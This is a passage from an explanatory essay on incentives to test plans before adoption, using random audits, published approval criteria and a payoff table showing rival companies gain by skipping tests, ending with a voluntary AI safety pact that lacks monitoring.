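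Random audits can cover the plans that go through untested. Suppose the committee tests one in four of these after adoption, which delays nothing. If the test catches 80 per cent of bad plans, a bad plan has a 20 per cent chance of exposure. A proposer who knows that a plan is bad will still submit it unless the penalty is more than four times what acceptance is worth. Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003, and Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that an audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent. This effect is real but modest, so audits are a poor substitute for testing the plans that could do the most harm before adoption.

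Agreeing the criteria in advance saves time and limits later arguments. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of medical device waited 7.2 months longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about its requirements. Besides publishing its pass mark, the benefit committee could announce a maximum length for the test and promise to vote within a month of a pass.

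None of this helps much if rivals gain by skipping the test. Suppose two companies are each considering a plan like the one in the break-even example, and each could test it for six months first. Adopting the plan untested is worth 12 to each company on average, and testing it first is worth 25.6. If only one company tests, the other's head start shifts 20 from the company that tested to the one that didn't.

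| | Company B tests | Company B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | 25.6 each | A gets 5.6, B gets 32 |
| Company A does not test | A gets 32, B gets 5.6 | 12 each |

A and B each gain 6.4 by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and end up with 12, less than half of what they could have had. A common rule that penalized skipping by more than 6.4 would make testing the better choice for both. Drug companies already work under such a rule in the American market, where none of them can sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval.

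A rule of this kind works only if somebody can tell who has broken it. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. A company that suspects its rivals of skipping their tests still has the same reason to skip its own.
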